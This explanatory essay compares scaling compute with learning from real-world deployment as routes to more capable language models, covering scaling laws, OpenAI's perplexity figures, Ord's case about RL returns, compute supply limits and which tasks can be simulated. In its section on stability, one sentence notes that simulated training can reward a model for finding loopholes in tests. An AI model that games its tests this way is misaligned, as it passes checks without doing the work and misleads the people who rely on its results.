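# Slow improvement from real-world feedback compared with fast scaling as a path to more capable AI

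## The two ways of improving a model, and what "sustainable" means here

Developers can improve large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in two ways. The first is scaling, which means using more computing power, data and money to train a model before releasing it. The second is learning from deployment, which means observing what happens when people use the model for real work and feeding the results back into it in small steps. Scaling drove most of the progress of the past decade. The two methods use different inputs and would probably run at different speeds, so when AI might change the economy on a large scale depends partly on whether scaling can keep driving progress and, if it can't, whether learning from deployment could take over.

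### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a model learns, in the strict sense, when it updates its weights.

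The first and broadest stage is pretraining. The model predicts what comes next in a huge body of text and other data, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts its weights after each error. The data already contain the right answers, so nobody has to grade the predictions, which is why developers could use so much of the internet.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, usually several times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored higher. The scorer can be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or a program that checks the result. When it is a program, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which announces a coding model from the code-editor company Cursor, describes one way to produce tasks that a program can check.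 An AI agent gets working software with a large set of tests, and deletes the code for one testable feature while keeping the rest working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests determine its reward. A simulated workplace like this, together with its tasks and scorer, is called an RL environment.

The pretraining and RL stages build on each other. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which three versions of a smaller model received different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then an identical RL run. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned more reward after it. "Scaling" therefore covers more than pretraining on more text. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) argued in January that the major recent gains were coming from using more computing power for RL.

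### Why learning stops at release

A frontier model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so a user who praises or corrects an answer doesn't change them. Developers have good reasons to keep them fixed. Transformer points out that if a model updated on every piece of feedback, hostile users could quickly teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would probably erase some of its earlier training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

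A released model can still adapt within a session. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), gives an example from writing essays with a model. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result, its next suggestion is good. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model uses the text in the session without changing its weights, so the adaptation is lost when the session ends.

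Products reduce the loss by storing facts about the user in a database and giving them to the model later. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, says in The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026) that the company's Muse Wonder model can carry information across "days, weeks, months". Remembering a user this way doesn't require updating the model's weights.

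The rule of fixed weights has experimental exceptions. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November 2026 study in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, without a training run. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

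### One product that uses both routes

Cursor's own coding model, Composer, shows how the two routes meet in practice. (SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports, renamed the editor Grok Build in November.)

The scaling half came first. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. It continued the pretraining on mostly code, then ran large-scale RL in simulated sessions with the same tools as the live product.

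*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor improves a model through deployment. The company puts a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) into the product, collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from customers' interactions with it, and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, and releases it if nothing important has got worse. One round takes about five hours. The team uses real customers because a simulation copies programmers badly, even though it can copy their computers quite faithfully.

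It is hard to say how much each half contributed. Cursor credits the improvements in Composer 2.5, which is built on the same Kimi model, to more training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. It also mentions 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, but does not list real use. In the same announcement, Cursor promises a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total computing power, and expects "a major leap" from it. So a company with a working feedback loop still looked to scale for its next big jump. This is suggestive evidence at best, because Cursor had just gained access to an enormous data centre and would have promoted scale anyway.

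The boundary between the halves isn't sharp either. Cursor chose its simulated RL tasks to reflect the most common uses of the product, so the people who designed the tasks passed some knowledge of real work on to the model.

Because nearly every developer will mix the routes, the useful comparison is between assumed mixtures. Three recur throughout:

- In the scaling trajectory, spending on training before release keeps its recent pace and continues to supply most of the growth in capability.
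- In the deployment trajectory, scaling slows and real use supplies most of the gains. Patel sketches a version of it in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A model works beside someone for a week, the person gives a thumbs up, and the developer distils what the model picked up during that week into the shared weights.
- In the combined trajectory, both continue together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, describes something close to this in a comment under Patel's 2025 essay: developers add a further training run every week, and eventually every day, with a rising share of data from real work.

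Even Patel's sketch begins with a lot of RLVR, because a model has to be competent before anyone will give it work it could learn from.

### Patel's argument and the laboratories' bet

Much of the comparison's present form comes from the essay that Patel published in June 2025. By his estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help with essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which he considered impressive, but he complained that they stayed at that level. A human editor who starts at the same level notices small things, works out what the audience likes, and is much better six months later. Patel thinks people are useful as employees more because of this ability to learn on the job than because of their raw intelligence.

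Patel illustrates this with a saxophone lesson. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead dismisses each pupil at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to a new pupil who has never touched the instrument. No pupil learns to play, however good the notes become. Each new pupil is like a fresh session with a model, and the notes are like the user's written instructions. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He was more optimistic about models that could learn on the job, because their copies could pool what they learned across the whole economy, and the result might amount to superintelligence without further advances in algorithms.

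In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the saxophone analogy underestimates the notes. He points out that they can run to millions of tokens, that the pupil can build tools, and that a user can send in the same pupil, in the same mental state, as often as necessary. He also suggests that if a few paragraphs in Patel's style are enough to make a model helpful, a user could supply a curated set of them at the start. This seems right for preferences that examples can convey, but it is less persuasive for skills that nobody can write down, where the saxophone analogy is strongest.

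Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects on different grounds in his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He suspects that people learn at work through something much like RL, by noticing when something went well or badly and updating. Current models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt (lower sample efficiency). Both are matters of degree and are improving. He adds that for many useful tasks, the main obstacle is something other than learning on the job.

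Patel disagrees with the laboratories, but his later account on the Dwarkesh Podcast summarizes their position generously. He says they are betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks, across thousands of RL environments, will acquire a general ability to make progress on unfamiliar problems. Poor sample efficiency in training would then matter little, because the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The developer may also not need to change the weights after release. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps six months of experience will one day fit into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once.

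People at the laboratories have also claimed that continual learning (acquiring skills after release without losing old ones) is needed but within reach. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas as predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. If they are right, the deployment trajectory becomes easier, but there is much less reason to pursue it if continual learning proves unnecessary.

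Patel responds to the bet by arguing that certain information exists only in deployment: how a particular organisation works, what its people want from the model, and which mistakes the model makes there. He has changed his view of training on verifiable outcomes. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called it "doomed" if a human-like learner was actually close, but his later essay treats it as the step that makes a model good enough to deploy. The later position is stronger and leaves a narrower disagreement over whether skills practised in simulation carry over to work that no simulation resembles. Patel calls that an open empirical question.

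### Three tests of "sustainable"

A route to more capable AI is sustainable if it can keep producing gains for years. That depends on three conditions, and a route can meet one and fail another.

Returns are the improvement gained from each additional unit of input. The input is mainly computing power for scaling and feedback from use for learning from deployment. Progress can continue while returns shrink if the input grows fast enough to compensate. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, though prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever doubt that it will be enough.

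Supply concerns how long the input can keep growing. Suppose each noticeable step in capability requires *k* times as much input as the one before, and the input grows by a factor of *g* each year. A step then takes ln *k* / ln *g* years. With *k* = 10 and *g* = 4, roughly the yearly growth in training compute that Patel cites, a step takes about 1.7 years. If *g* falls to 1.5, the same step takes 5.7 years, even though returns have not changed. Patel expects the roughly fourfold yearly growth in compute to end by about 2030. For deployment, Jackson and colleagues report that use of coding models has risen 10 to 100 times. But the number of interactions is a poor measure of supply, because a model learns very little from the millionth acceptance of the same kind of edit.

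The third condition is stability, meaning that the model stays sound while it changes. A developer who scales can examine a finished model for months before anyone depends on it, but one who learns from deployment changes a model that people are already using, based on data from those same people, and has to repeat the safety and quality checks each time. At Cursor's pace, that means several rounds of checks a day. Simulated practice can also damage a model, for instance by rewarding it for finding loopholes in the tests, but that damage arises before release.

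### What a forecast has to define

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. The two can arrive at different times because transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, while AGI is defined by its ability. A very able system might have little effect for years while firms work out how to use it, and a less able one might spread quickly and change a great deal.

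Neither term has an agreed threshold, so people who disagree about dates are sometimes disagreeing about definitions. Patel says the models of mid-2025 would not transform the economy if they never improved further. Zvi says they would, but notes that "transformational" has no consensus definition. Losing a fifth of white-collar jobs would be consistent with Patel's estimate, yet many people would call that a transformation.

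Patel's own forecasts avoid much of this trouble because he ties them to milestones that an observer could check. One is an AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The other is an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar role. Kokotajlo matched the first to a milestone of his own and found that he and Patel hardly differed on it but seriously disagreed about the second.

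The choice of definition also favours one trajectory or the other. Under the scaling trajectory, a developer could reach AGI before many firms had adopted it, so AGI may arrive well before transformative AI. Learning from deployment needs wide adoption, so the economic change would come with the growth in ability, or even before it.

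## Measuring what more compute buys and how long it can keep growing

Applying the returns test to scaling requires a number that improves as a developer uses more computing power (compute). In pretraining, that number is the loss. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave the token that actually comes next, the larger its penalty. The loss is the average penalty over text the model never saw in training, so a lower loss means better prediction.

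### The price of a lower loss

The loss falls as a power law in compute, so each equal proportional reduction in loss requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential version of this law for language models in 2020, but their results encouraged developers to build models that were too large for their training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to the team extrapolating from the early stages of many training runs instead of from completed runs.

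Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion weights, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. No model can get a loss below E, because even a perfect model couldn't predict exactly what somebody will write next. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and one shrinks as the model grows while the other shrinks as the data grow.

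Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights in a model times the amount of training data, so with fixed compute, a bigger model must be trained on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase both at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

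We can use the formula to calculate how much compute an improvement takes. Researchers usually quote exponents of 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b from the 2022 paper. Halving the model-size term then takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many weights. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as much data. Compute rises with the product of the two, so halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes 2.8 years.

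Those exponents, however, imply that data should grow faster than the model, which contradicts the paper's own advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and fitted the formula again. They found that the contradiction arose because the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, and rounding then distorted the published values. The published error margins were also implausibly narrow. They would have required over 600,000 experiments, and the original team had probably run fewer than 500. A fit like this is delicate because it has to estimate five constants at once. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to start the search from a grid of guesses (4,500 in the original set-up) and keep the best result.

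The refit gives exponents of about 0.348 and 0.366. Halving the reducible loss now takes 7.3 times the weights and 6.6 times the data, so the model and the data grow almost in step, as the paper advised. Together they require a little under 50 times the compute, or 2.4 years of growth at fivefold a year. The refit nearly halves the compute needed for one halving of the loss, but each further halving still multiplies compute by the same factor. Two in a row take about 2,400 times the compute with the refit and 8,300 times with the original exponents.

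These figures are the best case for 2022 methods, and actual figures can be higher or lower. Many developers train small models on far more data than the formula recommends because small models are cheaper to run. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, while the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 was trained on about 1,875, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

But methods also keep improving. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given loss falls about threefold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, this is equivalent to fifteenfold growth, which cuts the time for a halving to around a year and a half. Redwood suspects that methods for lowering the loss improved somewhat more slowly in the years before 2025, because developers had turned their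 attention to RL and better data.

A developer can use the formula to forecast the loss of a much larger model fairly well, but not to predict what the model will be able to do.

### OpenAI's figures for its own models

Frontier developers usually keep their models' losses secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He was proposing a common measure for safety limits, and the figures are also the best public evidence of how much pretraining has improved frontier models.

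Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next token. A model choosing among ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI held out of training.

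| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model behind OpenAI's recent mathematics results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing research questions |
| Range he expects to matter next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

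The perplexity column assumes natural logarithms, as is usual. The differences look tiny for such large changes in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

The path between these points is more useful for judging returns than the points themselves. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply during 2026. OpenAI attributes the steep drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

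A plateau of nearly three years could mean that more pretraining had stopped improving models, or that OpenAI had stopped scaling it up. In May 2025, Redwood Research couldn't tell which. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the largest pretraining runs it knew of, didn't seem much better than models with far less compute, but GPT-4.5 had probably not received effective RL and Grok 3 came from a company with weaker methods. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI hardware, favours the second explanation. By his account, the models that companies had released by the end of 2024 used essentially no more pretraining compute than GPT-4. He thinks the first models to benefit from a larger run were Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, with perhaps 8 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4. The fall in 2026 fits his explanation better than the first one, although nobody outside OpenAI can separate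 the effects of compute and research.

The figures have some measurement problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi warns that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new tokenizer produced longer ones, the plateau could hide some real progress. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written analyses of AI scaling, worries that the graph's whole shape is an artefact. Zvi doubts this but notes that the held-out dataset is small.

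Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead.

A larger problem for the returns test is that nobody knows the floor, E. If it is 0.5 for OpenAI's code, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the reducible loss, which by the 2024 exponents would take about 13 times the compute. If it is 0.6, the same drop removed 48%, which would take about 40 times. The exponents come from other data, so neither multiple is an estimate of the compute OpenAI used, but the difference shows how sensitive the result is to the floor. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, and each small gain to represent a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right,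 but a real slowdown would then be hard to recognise.

The figures also don't prove that a lower loss caused the mathematics results, because almost everything about the models improved over the same period, as Zvi points out. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

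Much of what has made models more capable since 2024 doesn't show up in perplexity. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and Pachocki acknowledges that this drastically raises their ability without lowering their perplexity. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning (RL). In October 2025, Ord argued that RL yields surprisingly little improvement for the compute it uses, and that the period when it could be scaled up with little compute was almost over.

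Ord starts by separating two effects of RL. It makes a model better at reasoning of a given length, and it lets the model make good use of much longer reasoning. In the early comparison he examined, most of the gain came from the longer reasoning, with chains of thought about 30 times as long. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference (the compute that runs the model) every time somebody uses the model, so longer reasoning adds to the cost of each use.

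Ord then compares how fast scores rise with each kind of compute. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts of the model's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school pupils. A hundred times more inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundred times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, which is half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. The charts for the next model, o3, show a similar trend, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. So ten times more RL raises scores about as much as three times more inference.

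Each jump between generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching such a jump through inference would take roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, matching one jump through RL would take about a million times more RL compute.

Companies could accept such poor returns because RL began as a tiny part of the training cost. If o1's RL cost 1% as much as its pretraining and o3's cost 10%, a tenfold increase in RL raised the total cost by only 9%. Ord estimates that by October 2025, RL had grown roughly a million-fold while the total cost had at most doubled. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From that point, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5, from two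 units to eleven, and each later tenfold increase multiplies it by almost ten. For another million-fold increase, xAI would need a million data centres the size of its 200,000-chip one.

Ord concludes that inference is the remaining way to turn compute into better results. He considers it a lesser way because it gives the model more time to work on a problem without making it more intelligent.

His accounting is hard to dispute, because once RL makes up half the budget, it can't keep growing much faster than the budget itself. The figure of a million is much shakier. It comes from multiplying several rough exchange rates, and the main one is based on charts of results from a single exam, with the numbers on the compute axis removed by OpenAI. If the slope for RL were two-thirds of the slope for inference instead of half, the equivalent of a GPT generation would take about 30,000 times more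 RL rather than a million times more. That is still very expensive, but it becomes conceivable that better methods could close much of the gap.

### Why longer tasks have not slowed training

Patel argues that training should slow down as models improve, because a scorer can grade only a finished task, and as the useful tasks get longer, each grade takes more compute. Ord similarly says that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information to learn from per unit of compute as next-token prediction does. But progress doesn't seem to have slowed.

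The software engineer Sean Goedecke offers three explanations in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* One is that developers may be wasting less compute. He thinks the efficiency of complex software depends more on avoiding serious mistakes than on having brilliant ideas, and he repeats a story that the first GPT-4 training run summed many small values in a number format that was too imprecise. Fixing enough such errors could more than offset the extra compute that increasingly long tasks require.

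People are bad at judging the intelligence of anything close to their own level. Users can see the mistakes of a model less able than they are, but improvements beyond their own level are harder to notice. Progress may therefore have slowed without anyone being able to tell.

Goedecke's remaining explanation is that capability depends on other traits besides intelligence, and that some of these take little compute to train. He cites an Apple paper in which researchers asked models to solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles by writing out every move. As he reads the outputs, the failing models identified that a puzzle needed many hundreds of steps and did not attempt it, although they could have written a program to solve it. Training on longer tasks may have taught later models to keep going, which would make them much more useful for a modest amount of compute.

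The point about persistence seems the most useful of the three, because it explains how a small RL run could produce a large jump. It is also a reason not to expect the jump to repeat, since a developer can teach a model persistence only once. Goedecke expects progress to keep coming in such "lightning strikes". That may happen, but it gives no basis for estimating how fast progress will be.

Ord's own calculation can also be questioned because it uses a fixed exchange rate between RL and pretraining. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* cites open-source work in which RL was much more effective on models that had received more pretraining compute, and Cursor's experiment with three versions of a small model gave the same result. If this holds at the frontier, the same progress through RL takes less compute whenever the base model improves, and OpenAI's base models improved a lot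 in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the company's September 2026 model to years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment, without separating their contributions.

Redwood Research also expected more room for RL than Ord did. In May 2025, it guessed that performance on software tasks would keep rising by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in RL, for at least two or three more such increases. It thought companies already had enough compute for about 30 times more RL than o3 had used. It saw the supply of useful RL environments as the bottleneck. Labour will limit RL before compute does if people have to build these environments by hand, but RL can keep growing more easily if AI systems can generate them. A separate limit is that more environments help only with skills a developer can simulate.

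### What the capability measures show

Ord's essay is more than a year old, so we can check for the slowdown he expected. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. By this measure, more than half of the pace has come with the reasoning methods that Ord considers nearly exhausted.

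The index does not show them running out. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 in April 2026 according to Epoch AI's table, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 according to Epoch's September 2026 page on the model. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the earlier trend. However, Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170, so a change in speed over a few months could easily go unnoticed.

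The cause of the trend is also unclear, because more RL, longer reasoning, better methods and renewed pretraining would all raise the same number. Ord could be right about RL even if progress continues, since renewed pretraining could make up the difference. OpenAI's perplexity figures make this quite plausible. They are stronger evidence against his premise that growth in pretraining had stalled than against his view of RL.

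Epoch AI's compute estimates suggest that capability only loosely follows the size of a single training run. Epoch puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations and GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, less than a seventh as many, yet GPT-5 has the higher score. Epoch marks both estimates as speculative, but it has more confidence in those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 142 in February 2025 with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 less than a year later with 5.8 × 10^24. Some of this reduction in compute may reflect smaller developers learning from the outputs of larger models, so it doesn't prove that the frontier could have advanced on so little compute. Still, the evidence supports Redwood's view in 2025 that better methods, more than bigger training runs, had produced most of the progress of the previous two years.

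METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure of progress that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Epoch AI finds that progress accelerated during 2024 by 90% on its own index and by 40% on METR's horizons, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL.

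After that, the models became too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its May 2026 page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to distinguish a model that can do two days of work from one that can do a week's. The series therefore gives strong evidence of acceleration up to early 2026, but very little evidence about whether it has continued, and it can't settle whether returns to RL have since declined.

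### When the growth of compute has to slow

Even with good returns, progress requires more compute every year. Redwood Research cites a trend of 4.5-fold yearly growth in the compute used for frontier training runs, but expected growth closer to 3.5-fold from 2025 onwards. Part of the earlier growth came from longer runs, which companies can't keep lengthening because a run that takes too long misses methods discovered in the meantime. The remaining sources of growth are spending, which had been growing about 2.6-fold a year, and compute per dollar, which had been growing about 1.35-fold.

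The next table applies different growth rates to the compute needed to halve the reducible loss. Its last row assumes that better methods keep cutting the required compute to a third of its previous level each year, even after hardware growth slows.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Years to halve the loss, 2022 exponents | Years to halve the loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.8 | 2.4 |
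| 3.5-fold | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.1 | 9.6 |
| 1.5-fold, with methods improving 3-fold | 3.0 | 2.6 |

If hardware growth slows, the outcome depends mostly on whether methods keep improving at their old rate. They may not, because researchers need compute to test new methods, and a company whose data centres have stopped growing can't add experiments as quickly each year. Automated AI research could offset this.

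Several people have independently estimated that hardware growth will slow near the end of the decade. Patel puts the slowdown at about 2030, arguing that chips, power and the share of the economy that goes into training can't keep quadrupling. Redwood Research suggested around 2029, because of limits on either investment or chip factories. It estimated in 2025 that AI chips already took about 15% of the relevant factory capacity, which left fewer than three doublings before AI used all of it. After that, growth would depend on building new factories. Redwood also expected that slower growth in compute would take perhaps two or three years to slow progress in AI.

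Nesov's forecast is the most detailed. He expects pretraining compute to grow steadily until about 2028. Models from 2028 to 2030 might then use about 900 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, in data centres that draw 2 gigawatts. The largest operational site in Epoch AI's September 2026 list, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, is xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A 2-gigawatt site would draw roughly twice as much power, which looks achievable. The next step would be harder, because a tenfold increase in compute would need nearly 7 gigawatts for one training system, even if new chips did three times as much work per watt.

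Nesov also points to chip memory as a limit. A developer can train a very large model and still be unable to run it cheaply, because serving it well requires groups of closely connected chips with enough combined fast memory. The same shortage makes RL on such a model inefficient, since RL consists largely of running the model. He thinks Nvidia's hardware won't handle models with around 30 trillion weights efficiently until late 2028 or 2029, though Google's own chips may do so about two years earlier. GPT-4.5 probably disappointed people partly because OpenAI released it before having suitable hardware for it.

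Text may run short at about the same time. In late 2024, Nesov estimated that a training run could reach 6 × 10^27 operations before the supply of natural text seriously interfered, and that developers might be able to push this to 5 × 10^28. A run with 900 times his estimate of GPT-4's compute would use about 1.8 × 10^28 operations, which falls between the two. He expects this limit to be more flexible than the limit on hardware, because developers can train on the same text several times and find ways for models to learn more from it.

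His forecasts have slipped before, which is a reason not to rely much on the exact year. In late 2024, he expected companies to build training systems worth $150 billion in 2026 and 2027, capable of runs of 5 × 10^28 operations. His later figure for 2028 to 2030 is little more than a third of that.

Nesov thinks the growth of pretraining will slow after about 2029 unless an AI company starts to earn around a trillion dollars a year. He thinks a company could quite possibly earn that much, but even then he expects only one more step of the kind the industry took every two years from 2022 to 2026. Chip production would need several years to catch up, so the step might not be complete until the mid-2030s.

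The leading companies' annual revenue is well short of a trillion dollars but growing very fast. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). A company at $70 billion has to grow about fourteenfold to reach a trillion. If its revenue triples every year, it gets there in early 2029, roughly in time to pay for another step. If its revenue only doubles every year, it gets there in mid-2030, and compute is likely to grow slowly for some years. OpenAI has recently been growing faster than either rate, having passed $20 billion only in 2025, but very few companies have kept up such growth from so large a base.

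Spending by the cloud companies that build most of the data centres is also growing at a rate that would be hard to sustain. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports a rise of 77% on the previous year. Three more years at that rate would bring the total to about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of current US economic output. Investors might finance that if AI revenue had reached trillions of dollars by then. Otherwise, a lack of money would slow the growth before a shortage of chips or electricity did.

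Developers could also choose to stop earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to cross certain limits, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS notes that he did not specify a first limit or a date. A limit based mainly on perplexity would restrict pretraining far more than learning from deployment, because a model can become much better at its users' work without predicting held-out code any better.

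## Sorting the skills that can be practised in simulation from those that need the real world

How far RL environments can take a model depends on which skills developers can simulate in them. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel proposed that a task has to be both checkable and "grindable", meaning that a developer can run it thousands of times in parallel from the same starting point. He reached this conclusion because he was puzzled that models had improved so slowly at computer use (operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard). A program can easily check whether an order went through or a tax return arrived, so if being checkable were enough, RLVR should work about as well for computer use as it does for coding.

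### Why repetition matters

In a coding task, a thousand agents each get an identical copy of a container (a sealed package of files and software) and try to add the same missing feature. They start from the same state, so their scores differ only through what they did or through luck. With enough attempts the luck averages out, and training can favour what the better attempts had in common.

Suppose that rereading the instructions before submitting raises a model's chance of success from 50% to 55%. To distinguish that gap from chance by two standard errors, a common minimum, the developer needs about 800 attempts with the habit and 800 without it. Running all 1,600 at once in copies of a container takes no longer than a single attempt. If each attempt is a new company, the developer has to found 1,600 companies and wait years for the results. The companies would also differ in so many other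 ways that 1,600 would be far too few.

A purchase on a live website falls in between. The result is quick and easy to check, but Patel points out that Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand agents using the same checkout. Developers can get round this by building their own copies of shops, email services and office software. He considered this too laborious to do on a large scale in mid-2026, but he expects computer use to improve a lot once models can build accurate copies themselves. A court case is much harder to practise because the verdict may take years, and nobody can rerun the trial with a different opening argument.

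| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can a developer restart it from the same state? | Wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to software in a container | Yes, with tests | Yes | Minutes to hours |
| Buying something on a live website | Yes | No, the site blocks mass automated attempts | Minutes |
| Buying something on a copied website | Yes | Yes, once somebody has built the copy | Minutes |
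| Winning a court case | Yes, there is a verdict | No | Months to years |
| Building a company | Partly, through profits | No | Years |

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar point in November 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says an environment must allow a model to start again, make many attempts, and get a reward for the result.

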